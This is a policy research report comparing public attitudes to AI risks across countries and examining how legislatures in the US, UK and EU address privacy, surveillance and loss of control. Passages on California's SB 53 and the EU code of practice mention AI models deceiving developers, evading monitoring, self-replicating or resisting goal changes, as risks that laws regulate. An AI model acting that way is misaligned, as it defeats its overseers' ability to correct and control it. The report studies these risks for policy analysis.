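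News coverage is another possible explanation, but the amount of coverage explains little. People in richer countries do hear more about AI. Across Pew's 25 countries, the correlation between GDP per person and the share who had heard a lot about AI was 0.81. But the correlation between that share and the share mainly concerned, calculated from Pew's published percentages, is only about 0.36. More than half of people in Japan and France had heard a lot about AI, but only 28% in Japan and 35% in France were mainly concerned. In Brazil, 22% had heard a lot and 48% were mainly concerned. The content of coverage might explain more, since Japanese and American newspapers may describe AI differently.

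Surveys seem to conflict on whether fear of AI rises with use. Gallup found more fear in wealthy countries with many daily users. In Mandate's survey, the more negative publics used AI less, with 37% of Britons and 47% of Americans using a chatbot every week, compared with 65% of Spaniards. Pew found that within countries, people who were online almost constantly were more likely to be excited about AI.

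These results can all be true. In a hypothetical rich country, 60% of people use AI, and 40% of users and 60% of non-users are worried, which makes 48% overall. In a hypothetical poorer country, 20% use AI, and 20% of users and 30% of non-users are worried, which makes 28% overall. The country with more users is more worried, even though users are less worried than non-users in both. Something other than use must then explain the difference between the two countries.

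Social Europe suggests more local reasons for the divide within the West. Data centres have met more opposition in the United States, where 63% said having one next door would be bad news, roughly two to three times the share in European countries. The article also argues that Europe has not yet had a wave of job losses attributed to AI. Neither reason depends on whether people picture AI as a tool or an agent.

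### Evidence from China

Public First, Mandate, Pew's 2025 survey and the 2023 British survey all left out China. Among the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed, 8.4% covered China, compared with 28.3% for the United States. Dreksler and colleagues note that people in China are often more positive about AI, and GlobeScan found Generation Z far less anxious in China than in the United States, where young people were among the most anxious in its survey.

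Chinese people may still worry about surveillance despite this. People can answer a general question about anxiety without mentioning the government, and answers to a direct question about state cameras are hard to interpret. Respondents who believe the state monitors them have good reason to suspect that it might see their answers too. The people most afraid of surveillance would then be the least likely to admit it, so a low figure could mean that people are content or that they are being cautious.

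A list experiment is one way around this problem. Researchers show half of the sample three harmless worries, such as traffic or the price of food, and ask only how many apply. The other half sees the same list plus "the government using AI to watch people". If the first group averages 1.6 worries and the second 1.9, about 30% of people worry about government surveillance with AI, but no respondent has had to say whether they do. The method needs large samples because the estimate depends on a small difference between two noisy averages. Respondents also have to believe that researchers can't work out their individual answers.

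### How comparable are the answers?

Ipsos ran its survey on its online platform, Global @dvisor. Where many people have little internet access, online samples tend to include too many urban and educated people. Pew's data suggest that this makes emerging economies look more optimistic than they are, since people with less education were generally more concerned than excited. The distortion is probably smaller in Canada or Germany, where nearly everyone is online, so some of the gap between rich and poor countries may come from the survey method.

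Sampling may also explain a conflict between two studies. *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) found that people in emerging economies reported more AI training and literacy than people in advanced ones, while Pew found that people in poorer countries had heard much less about AI. Pew interviewed people face to face in ten countries, including India, Kenya and Nigeria, so it could reach those who were never online. Even with these better samples, concern was far lower in Nigeria (24%) and India (19%) than in the United States.

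Missing answers partly explain the Indian result. The three options in Pew's question add up to 74% in India, so about a quarter of people gave no answer, presumably because many had never heard of AI. Among those who answered, about 26% were mainly concerned, which is still half the American level. Question wording probably explains more of the gap between Pew's figure for India and GlobeScan's much higher one, because GlobeScan did not ask people to weigh their concern against their excitement.

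People in some countries are also more likely to agree with statements or choose the strongest option on a scale. In Ipsos polling, Africans had the highest rates of concern about online privacy, trust in AI and support for regulation. They may sincerely hold all three views, but this tendency would produce the same result. It would affect the privacy question less, because that question offered answers in opposite directions and a middle option.

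Translation adds further uncertainty. "Concerned" can mean frightened or interested, and a translator has to pick one. "Losing control of AI" could become a phrase about machines escaping or about users failing to operate them correctly. Researchers can check for this by having a second translator turn each question back into English, but even when a question passes the check, respondents in Lagos and Seoul may think of different events when they read it.

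## Do lawmakers take up the public's concerns?

Members of the US Congress seem to talk more about AI when the public does, but there is little evidence that the public decides which risks they talk about. The most thorough study covers the years before ChatGPT. Newer evidence comes mostly from small surveys of lawmakers and their staff, and from cases where an industry or a campaign group brought a risk to a legislature's attention.

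### Tweets from the public and from Congress

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) tested whether Congress follows the public on AI. The study used about 4.9 million public messages on Twitter (now X) with the hashtag #AI and 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress, all from 2017 to 2019. As a second sign of the public mood, it used 5,773 *New York Times* articles that mentioned AI. AI was a minor subject in Congress at the time. Members sent about 1.1 million tweets over the three years, and fewer than half of the members who tweeted ever mentioned AI.

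A program sorted the messages into three issue frames by searching for keywords. Words such as "growth" and "startup" marked the innovation frame, which presents AI as a source of economic gains. "China" and "arms race" marked the competition frame. The ethics frame covered most other worries, including privacy, bias, safety, unemployment and misinformation. A message could fit several frames or none.

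Public and congressional tweets could both have increased simply because AI became more prominent, so a plain comparison of the two would be misleading. Schiff's main models mostly compare changes from one week to the next instead. In simplified form:

change in Congress's tweets = *β* × change in the public's tweets + error

The error term allows for momentum in Congress's own tweeting. A positive *β* means that Congress tweets more about AI in weeks when the public does. Schiff ran the model for all tweets about AI and then for each frame separately. The table shows how much Congress's weekly tweet count rose when the public's rose by one standard deviation. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least that strong, and researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

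| Frame | Share of public tweets on AI | Share of Congress's tweets on AI | Rise in Congress's tweets | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tweets on AI | 100% | 100% | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 19% | 28% | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 5% | 28% | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 4% | 13% | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The 22.4% amounts to about one and a half extra tweets a week from the whole of Congress. Schiff concludes that the public influences how much Congress talks about AI in general and about its economic side, but has no special influence on its attention to ethics. Even so, ethics went from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half in three years, while its share of the public's tweets rose only from 5% or 6% to 8%.

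The ethics result is inconclusive. Schiff's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −5% to +31%, which includes both zero and the 20.2% for innovation. In a sample of the public's tweets that Schiff checked by hand, the program's keywords had also found only 70% of those about ethics, compared with 95% of those about innovation. Errors of this kind usually make a real association look weaker.

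It is also unclear whether Congress was following the public or the public was following Congress. When Schiff reversed the model, a similar rise in Congress's tweets went with only 2.4% more tweets from the public. This smaller percentage doesn't show that the public leads, because both versions measure how closely the same two series move together within a week, and their p-values are almost identical (0.003 and 0.002). The percentages probably differ mainly because Congress's count of about seven tweets a week varies far more, in proportion, than the public's count of 31,000.

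A second type of model gives better evidence because it uses earlier weeks to predict later ones. In that model, the public's tweets explained 9% to 10% of the variation in Congress's attention to AI, while Congress explained almost none of the variation in the public's. Yet when Schiff reran the simpler models using only public tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier, the effects shrank and lost statistical significance. If a company unveiled a striking AI system, the public and Congress could both tweet about it in the same week without either following the other. The association was strongest among the 42 members who tweeted most about AI, but they probably also followed AI news most closely.

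People who add #AI to their tweets are also unrepresentative of voters. Schiff notes that Twitter users tend to be younger, more educated, more urban and more often male than the population. Only about one in twenty of these tweets touched on ethics, whereas most Americans in recent polls expect AI to harm their privacy. Congress may have been following people who were enthusiastic about AI. That would fit an earlier study Schiff cites, by Barberá and colleagues. Across 100 policy topics, they found that the general public did not lead Congress, though more attentive groups, such as each party's supporters, had a modest influence.

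The study counted keywords for privacy, safety and "human control" toward the same ethics frame, so even a strong effect for that frame would not have shown whether the public steers Congress toward privacy or toward loss of control. Schiff mentions a 2017 Department of Homeland Security analysis with separate frames called "Threat to Humanity" and "Fueling the Surveillance Machine". Repeating the study with those two frames, on messages from 2023 onward, would test the hypothesis almost directly.

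### What state legislators wanted

For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) emailed a survey about AI to 7,355 US state legislators in December 2021. By early 2022, 129 legislators or their staff, from 44 states, had taken part.

Privacy was the most popular subject for a new law, with 64% in favour, including 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans. Requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products came second, with 45%. Most (65%) thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and 73% agreed more with a statement that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern than with one that played them down.

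These priorities look much like the public's, but legislators had no way to put loss of control first in the survey. They chose from a list of ten kinds of law, which included rules on facial recognition, deepfakes and hiring algorithms but nothing about keeping AI systems under human control. A legislator worried about control might have ticked "risk assessments", although the question didn't specify which risks companies would assess. A legislator could also support a privacy law because of data brokers or hackers, without thinking of AI.

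Fewer than 2% of the legislators contacted took part. With 129 answers, the 64% support for a privacy law has a margin of error of about eight points from chance alone, but who chose to answer matters more. The sample resembled all state legislators in gender, chamber and years of service, but 65% were Republicans, compared with 54% of the full population. Correcting for party would raise support only to about 65%. Legislators interested in AI were probably also overrepresented, because they are more likely to open an email about it, and no correction can remove that bias. Nobody from California or Texas took part, and California has since passed some of the country's most important AI laws.

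Jacobson and colleagues also asked legislators to rank seven groups by how important it was to listen to them on AI policy. Republicans ranked private companies a standard deviation higher than Democrats did and were also more inclined to listen to the public. Democrats leaned more toward academics, the federal government and international bodies. On ethical and social questions, both parties ranked academic researchers and think tanks second on average. Legislators may therefore be more likely to listen to a professor who warns about a particular risk than to a voter who worries about it.

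Legislators may not have had separate views on each risk. Among the 91 who answered all 12 questions in a set, a single dimension explained 54% of the variation in answers. Legislators at one end stressed innovation, and those at the other stressed ethics and regulation. Their positions had little to do with party. This resembles Brauner and colleagues' finding that much of the German public seemed to judge AI from one general feeling.

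### Why transparency passed more easily than fairness

To see what legislators did as well as what they said, Jacobson and colleagues studied the debates over five early state laws.

| Law | What it did | Harm at the centre of the debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Opened to public inspection the workings of software that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial | Secrecy | Unanimous |
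| Illinois, 2019 | Made employers tell applicants, and get their consent, before AI reviews their video interviews | Privacy and secrecy | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021 | Made employers report applicants' race when AI alone decides who gets an in-person interview | Racial bias | Some Republicans opposed it |
| Colorado, 2021 | Made insurers test their pricing for discrimination and report the results | Racial and other discrimination | Party line |
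| Colorado, 2022 | Paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools | Several, including racial bias | Republicans split |

In Idaho, the original bill would have required proof that the software was free of bias. Opponents said that racial bias in algorithms was only theoretical, while the unfairness of cash bail was real. The bill's Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, then argued instead that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each fact about a defendant. The legislature dropped the requirement on bias and passed the rest. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union also helped by describing a lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in Medicaid decisions, which interested some legislators who had opposed the bill.

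Voters played little visible part in the bill. Jeff Clayton, who led a trade group for companies that insure bail, was central to drafting it. The software threatened those companies because it could lead judges to release more defendants without bail. The law may therefore owe more to an industry protecting its business than to public unease about secret algorithms.

Jacobson and colleagues call this strategy "subsystem shopping". Since AI touches so many policy fields, advocates can attach a bill to whichever field gives it the best chance. Secrecy and privacy weren't strongly associated with either party, whereas racial discrimination brought in an old partisan dispute. Mild rules also suited both parties. Republicans could accept a duty to notify job applicants because it cost employers little, and Democrats could treat it as a first step. The Chamber of Commerce supported the 2019 Illinois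 bill, and one Democrat worried that notifying applicants would help employers justify using AI.

When bills need votes from both parties, lawmakers can favour some risks over others whatever the public thinks. Suppose voters are equally worried that AI will expose their data and that it will unfairly reject their job applications. Bills that address the first worry will pass more often, and anyone who judged voters' priorities by counting laws would wrongly conclude that they cared more about privacy. The effect should be weaker where one party has enough votes to act alone, as Colorado's Democrats did on insurance in 2021.

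The five laws are only suggestive evidence, because they differed in more than the harm they addressed. Reporting applicants' race is more work for an employer than sending a notice. Ten insurance associations opposed the Colorado insurance bill, while only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill and six academics supported it. Republicans may have been responding to the burden on business or to the lobbying rather than to the subject of race. The researchers also left out bills that failed, so they cannot say how often transparency bills succeed. And privacy may not unite the parties in Congress as it did in the state survey. *Framing AI Regulation in Congress* (Listokin, 2026) reports that in the 2025 debate over a moratorium on state AI laws, Democrats stressed privacy, equity and child safety, while Republicans stressed competitiveness and national security.

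By the same reasoning, loss of control could interest both parties, because it is a new problem with no long partisan history, like the secrecy of algorithms in Idaho. They could still disagree about the remedy, since 67% of Democrats in the state survey wanted governments to regulate AI formally, compared with 38% of Republicans. Legislators also split over autonomous weapons, the closest thing in the survey to AI that acts by itself, with 65% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans saying the risks outweighed the benefits. That split may have more to do with attitudes to the military than with fear of AI, as the parties were similarly far apart on police use of AI (51% and 18%). They nearly agreed on personalised recommendations (53% and 48%), which the survey linked to privacy, misinformation and polarisation.

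### How lawmakers picture AI

Pollsters rarely ask lawmakers to rank the risks of AI, and even more rarely ask how they picture it. The available surveys suggest that many lawmakers have only a vague picture. YouGov asked 108 members of the UK Parliament about AI in May 2023 for Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023). While 44% were optimistic about AI, only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* reports that 67% of MPs in YouGov's polling for Appraise were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. This worry is more about what people do with AI than about what AI does by itself.

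Congressional aides' views matter because aides draft much of what members propose. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) reports that 57% of House and Senate staff wanted a combination of federal and state rules on AI. According to BriefGlance's *Congressional Aides Prefer Hybrid AI Regulation Over Federal Preemption*, a short summary of the same survey, staff from both parties were concerned about "black-box" algorithms and bias. If so, both parties worry about bias and disagree only about how to remedy it. Neither account ranks these concerns against surveillance or loss of control.

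Studies of what lawmakers say have a similar gap. *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023) analysed hearings of the European Parliament's special committee on AI to see how members understood bias and discrimination. Because the study started from one type of harm, it is a poor guide to which harms members would have raised first.

In Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi, who studied 181 state bills on AI from 2018 to 2022, was asked about public talk of human extinction and mass unemployment. Parinandi's general impression was that lawmakers were treating AI as "a fairly normal policy problem", and that large companies, which saw it as a chance for profit, were leading the discussion. Parinandi also thought that lawmakers struggled to find out what the public wanted from AI policy. These remarks date from August 2025, so they don't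 cover how lawmakers saw AI after the events of 2026.

National security specialists seem more concerned about AI acting without human approval. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 of them for *AI and the Future of National Security* and found urgent concern about catastrophic risks. The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 96% said humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that some complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials". The respondents are not lawmakers, though they may advise them, and their jobs lead them to think more about weapons than about consumer data. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, supported the survey.

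Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* (2026) describes a survey of 2,060 US federal policymakers and senior staff. It found that 27% used AI to inform their views on a topic, up from 17% in 2025 and about the same as the share who used experts or web searches. Lawmakers who mostly use AI to summarise documents may come to see it as a tool, whatever their constituents fear, but nobody seems to have tested this.

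### Public pressure or elite cues?

Elite cues are signals from experts, companies, campaigners or party leaders about which problems matter and what to do about them. They can be mistaken for public pressure because voters and lawmakers often receive the same signals. For the risk of losing control of AI, elite cues are easier to find in the record than public pressure.

The clearest examples come from the United Kingdom. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records a January debate in which Lord Fairfax of Cameron told the House of Lords that superintelligence was the most pressing issue facing humanity. He thanked the campaign group ControlAI for help with the speech, and cited the head of the security service MI5, Nobel Prize winners and the heads of AI companies. Members of the Lords are not elected, so voters have little direct influence over them.

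ControlAI has also reached elected members. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent the development of superintelligence, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*. It is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an amendment that would require the government to consider superintelligence a national security threat. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored the amendment, including two who had already signed up to ControlAI's campaign.

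Lawmakers also hear from companies. In September 2026, OpenAI emailed congressional offices to urge them to pass AI safety legislation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

Public opinion may still have helped campaigners succeed in Parliament, because they could tell MPs that voters agreed with them. *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (Perrigo, February 2025) reported a poll in which the British public wanted far stricter rules on AI than the government did. This support existed almost a year before the Lords debate, but it had not been enough to change government policy. ControlAI also gives citizens tools for contacting their representatives. The letters MPs receive about superintelligence may express sincere opinions, but their number and timing may depend mostly on the campaign.

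Researchers could use timing to separate the two influences. If voters lead, their concern should rise before speeches and campaigns do, and researchers would need daily data to see it. Even then they could miss some of the public's influence, because lawmakers try to anticipate what voters will resent. Parinandi found that states were less likely to adopt AI policies when inflation and unemployment rose, and suggested that lawmakers did not want the blame for policies that might seem to displace workers. Voters in those states could have influenced the law without saying anything about AI.

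Comparing individual lawmakers would help more. If public pressure matters, members from the most worried districts should act sooner, especially if they face close elections. If elite cues matter more, the first to act should be members who have met campaigners or sit on committees that hear from experts. Researchers could compare members of the same party who had the same briefing but represent districts with different levels of concern. They would need polls large enough to measure opinion in each district and records of who briefed whom.

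Cases where the public and elites disagree are more informative than cases where they agree. If voters, professors and companies all want a privacy law, its passage doesn't show which group influenced lawmakers. Public pressure is a much better explanation when a legislature restricts a technology that voters dislike but most experts and companies defend.

Schiff and Schiff (2024), in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, found that stories about AI persuaded US state legislators just as much as expert information did. Constituents can therefore influence lawmakers by describing how AI harmed them, even if they don't know how it works. But lobbyists can tell the same stories, and until the autonomous cyberattacks of 2026, voters had far more stories about misused data than about losing control of AI. A similar experiment could give some legislators a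 poll of their own constituents and others an expert briefing, then compare the questions they ask and the bills they support.

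## Which risks have lawmakers written into bills and laws?

Far more AI documents from American lawmakers mention privacy than mention AI pursuing its own goals. Most of these mentions are brief, and many are in bills that failed. States have passed many more AI laws about deepfakes than about either data privacy or loss of control.

### What the documents mention

The largest count comes from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The latest update, which CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) announced in April, covers more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, CSET's archive of laws, regulations, standards and proposals that deal directly with AI.

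The researchers used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score every document on each of 24 risks. According to CSET, they chose it in a pilot study that compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. A score of 1 means the document does not mention the risk. A score of 2 means it has a few sentences on the risk but no specific measures against it. A score of 3, or "good coverage", means it sets out clear measures, usually in a paragraph or more. The document has to address the risk itself, so a bill that creates an AI oversight board should not count as covering "governance failure" unless it describes how oversight might fail.

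According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the five risks covered in the most documents are weak security in AI systems, governance failure, unreliable AI, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The risks covered in the fewest are the welfare of AI systems, dangers from several AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work, concentration of power and environmental harm. AI pursuing its own goals is in neither group.

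*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) gives exact figures for 684 of the documents. These are federal bills, laws, orders and agency documents whose last major activity was between January 2020 and January 20, 2026.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak security in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
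| Unreliable AI | 261 | 38% | 71 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Lack of transparency | 163 | 24% | 72 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19% | 50 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9% | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Several AI systems interacting | 9 | 1% | 1 |

Privacy appears in almost five times as many documents as AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment). Federal lawmakers and officials seem to think of misalignment much less often than privacy, but the documents that mention it are just as likely to cover it well (26% for each risk).

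These categories don't match the ones needed to test the hypothesis. Surveillance shares a category with disinformation, while loss of control could fall under AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities or loss of human agency. A document can mention several risks, so adding the counts could include it more than once. Between 184 and 314 documents mention privacy or the category that includes surveillance, and between 123 and 225 mention at least one of the three categories that might include loss of control. These ranges overlap, so the five-to-one ratio depends on a narrow definition of loss of control. Privacy's lead is probably real, though, because "dangerous capabilities" also includes weapons and hacking tools that people might misuse.

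### How far to trust the counts

In these figures, a minor bill counts as much as a law or a major executive order. A summary of the April update in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (learnbydoingwithsteven, 2026) reports that 44% of the legally binding documents were in force, 43% were defunct and 12% were proposals. The counts are therefore a reasonable measure of legislative attention but a poor measure of what companies have to do.

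The MIT researchers also found that the language model tends to count a risk as covered when a document merely contains language about governance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's older *AI Governance Map* page warns that the model applied the category "governance failure" so poorly that the category's high ranking was unusable. A similar error could inflate the count for privacy, since a defence bill might tell an agency to respect privacy without discussing any way that AI threatens it. About three quarters of the privacy mentions (136 of 184) were minimal. The method was also tested on only six documents, though it scores more than a thousand, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative is still validating it systematically.

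AGORA also underrepresents privacy, because it mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, and many privacy laws do just that. For example, a law that restricts the sale of location data protects people from AI companies as much as from any others, but it would probably not be in the archive.

The choice of documents can reverse the ranking. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, an essay from April 2026, scored 21 laws, declarations and company policies from 0 to 3 on how well they covered 29 risks. "Alignment and control" ranked first among eight groups of risks, with an average of only 1.04. But the essay selected documents partly for their relevance to frontier AI and included AI companies' safety policies. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, while the EU AI Act scored 1.3. AI companies write a lot about controlling their models, so including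 their policies raises the average for that group.

### What the states have passed

State legislatures have passed many more AI laws than Congress. *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden 2026, Institute for Family Studies) categorizes 276 AI-related laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025.

| Subject | Laws | States |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 82 | 38 |
| Budgets and funding | 43 | 28 |
| Automated decisions in areas such as hiring and insurance | 24 | 13 |
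| Transparency, including safety plans for frontier models | 19 | 10 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 8 |
| Data privacy | 5 | 5 |

Thirty percent of the 276 laws address deepfakes, which are AI-generated or altered content that shows real people doing or saying things they never did. Less than 2% address data privacy. Only 33 of the laws place specific duties on companies or others that develop or use AI.

Hayden concludes that the laws express a growing consensus among Americans. That may be true of deepfakes, but most Americans also expect AI to make their personal information less secure, and legislators passed only five AI laws on data privacy in three years. They would probably have passed more if they were simply turning common fears into laws.

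Deepfakes may be easier to legislate against than data collection. They have identifiable victims and culprits, and legislators can often extend an existing law on fraud or child abuse images. A limit on data collection affects many more businesses. Hayden's memo doesn't show how much these practical advantages mattered compared with public anger about deepfakes. The institute also wants Congress to leave room for state laws, so it has a reason to present those laws as what the public wants.

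### Limits on faces and data

Privacy laws usually restrict an act, such as scanning a face or selling a profile, whatever technology is involved. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is the best-known American example. Before a private company collects a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan, it must tell the person in writing what it is collecting and why, and get their written consent. A company that breaks the law through negligence owes up to $1,000 to each person affected, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. People can sue the company themselves.

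Newer laws apply the same approach to AI. Hayden describes a 2025 Colorado law that requires schools to get consent before using facial recognition in the curriculum, and a Texas law from the same year that limits the use of biometric data to train AI for some commercial purposes. Connecticut now requires companies to disclose the data they use to train their models. Someone who pictures AI as a watcher would recognise the danger in all three laws, which doesn't depend on AI having goals of its own.

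### What frontier AI laws require

Frontier AI laws place duties on developers because of what their models might do. California passed the first, SB 53, in September 2025. It covers any developer that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Most of the duties apply only to "large" developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

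A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses whether a model could be catastrophically dangerous and how it will respond. The framework must cover models the company uses only internally, including the risk that one circumvents human oversight. Before or when it releases a new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery, or warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. If the company fails to publish or report, makes a misleading statement about these risks, or breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

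SB 53 explicitly includes loss of control but defines catastrophe narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Helping with weapons is mainly a misuse risk, while evading control is close to loss of control. If a model escaped its developer for a week but hurt no one and damaged nothing, the escape alone would not be a catastrophe under the law.

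The rules on reporting incidents go slightly further. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. This part of the law best fits the picture of AI as an agent that might stop obeying, because the developer has to report the deception even if no one has been hurt.

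New York's RAISE Act became much more like California's law after the New York legislature passed it. According to Hayden, the original version would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recounts that when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad obligations without enough detail. The legislature then agreed to amendments, which Hochul signed in March 2026, replacing the original article with one mainly about transparency, reporting and disclosure. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

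Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly identical to California's and New York's (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois is also the first state to make large developers pay an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

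California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have used an incentive instead of a penalty. Private organisations approved by the state would have certified AI developers that met their safety standards. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries or property damage.

The table compares these measures with Illinois's biometric law. The New York penalties come from a bill summary by BillTrack50.

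| Measure | Who it covers | What triggers a duty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois biometric law (2008) | Private companies | Collecting a fingerprint, voiceprint or face scan | Up to $1,000 or $5,000 per person |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Meeting these thresholds, releasing a model or discovering an incident | Up to $1 million per violation |
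| New York RAISE Act (amended 2026) | Much the same developers | Much the same events | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Much the same developers | Much the same events, plus an annual audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| California SB 813 (2025 bill) | Developers that volunteer | Applying for certification | No fine for staying out |

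Frontier AI laws address far larger harms than biometric privacy laws do, but their fines can be much smaller. A company that negligently scanned the faces of 100,000 people in Illinois without their consent could owe $100 million. A frontier developer that hid a critical incident in California could owe $1 million for that violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

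The computing threshold is another weakness. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks too. From January 2027, a state agency must recommend each year whether to change the definitions.

### The shutdown requirement that failed

SB 53 does not require developers to be able to shut down their models. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 and covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have needed a way to promptly shut down the model and any copies under its control. SB 1047 was probably the closest any American legislature had come to enacting a law based on the fear of an AI that nobody can stop.

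Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system was used in a risky setting, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report became the basis for SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as "very light-touch". The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls it a weaker sequel. The center's political arm had sponsored SB 1047, but its assessment is hard to attribute to disappointment alone because the committee reached a similar one.

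SB 53 may have dropped the shutdown requirement because companies find it easier to accept a duty to publish a plan than a duty to build a safeguard. Newsom's main objection does not fully explain the change, because SB 53 still singles out large companies and large models, and it kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Voters who fear losing control of AI would probably prefer the shutdown requirement, so in this case the law moved away from the remedy that best addresses their fear.

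### Surveillance and control in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act addresses both fears. Its first bans took effect in February 2025. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photographs from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. Military and national security uses are exempt. A company that breaks one of these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

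Since August 2025, the act has also placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

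Loss of control is less prominent in the act than surveillance. None of the act's articles lists it as a risk, though one paragraph of the preamble mentions problems of control related to alignment with human intentions. But the general-purpose code of practice, published in July 2025, includes loss of control among the four systemic risks that companies signing its safety chapter must always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Its possible sources, according to the code, include deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. A company that signs has to decide in advance how much of each risk it will accept, then test its models against that limit. Signing is voluntary, and a company that refuses, as Meta did, can try to show in some other way that it complies with the act.

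Some of the act's protections against surveillance have been delayed. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to move the duties for many "high-risk" systems from August 2026 to December 2027, according to an analysis by the law firm Covington & Burling summarised by Jaganathan (2026) in *Daily Briefing*. These systems include software that police use to search recorded footage for a face, which the act regulates but does not ban. The same deal added bans, starting December 2, 2026, on AI-generated sexual images made without consent and on AI-generated child abuse material. Like most deepfake laws in American states, these new bans address misuse.

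The act's history gives some support to the idea that changing pictures of AI affect the law. The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, restricted facial recognition but had no specific rules for general-purpose models. The rules for models with systemic risk emerged in 2023, after millions of people had used a general-purpose model through ChatGPT. But ChatGPT also changed what experts, companies and officials told lawmakers. National industrial interests mattered too, since France, Germany and Italy argued in November 2023 that developers of these models should regulate themselves.

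### Do the laws match public opinion?

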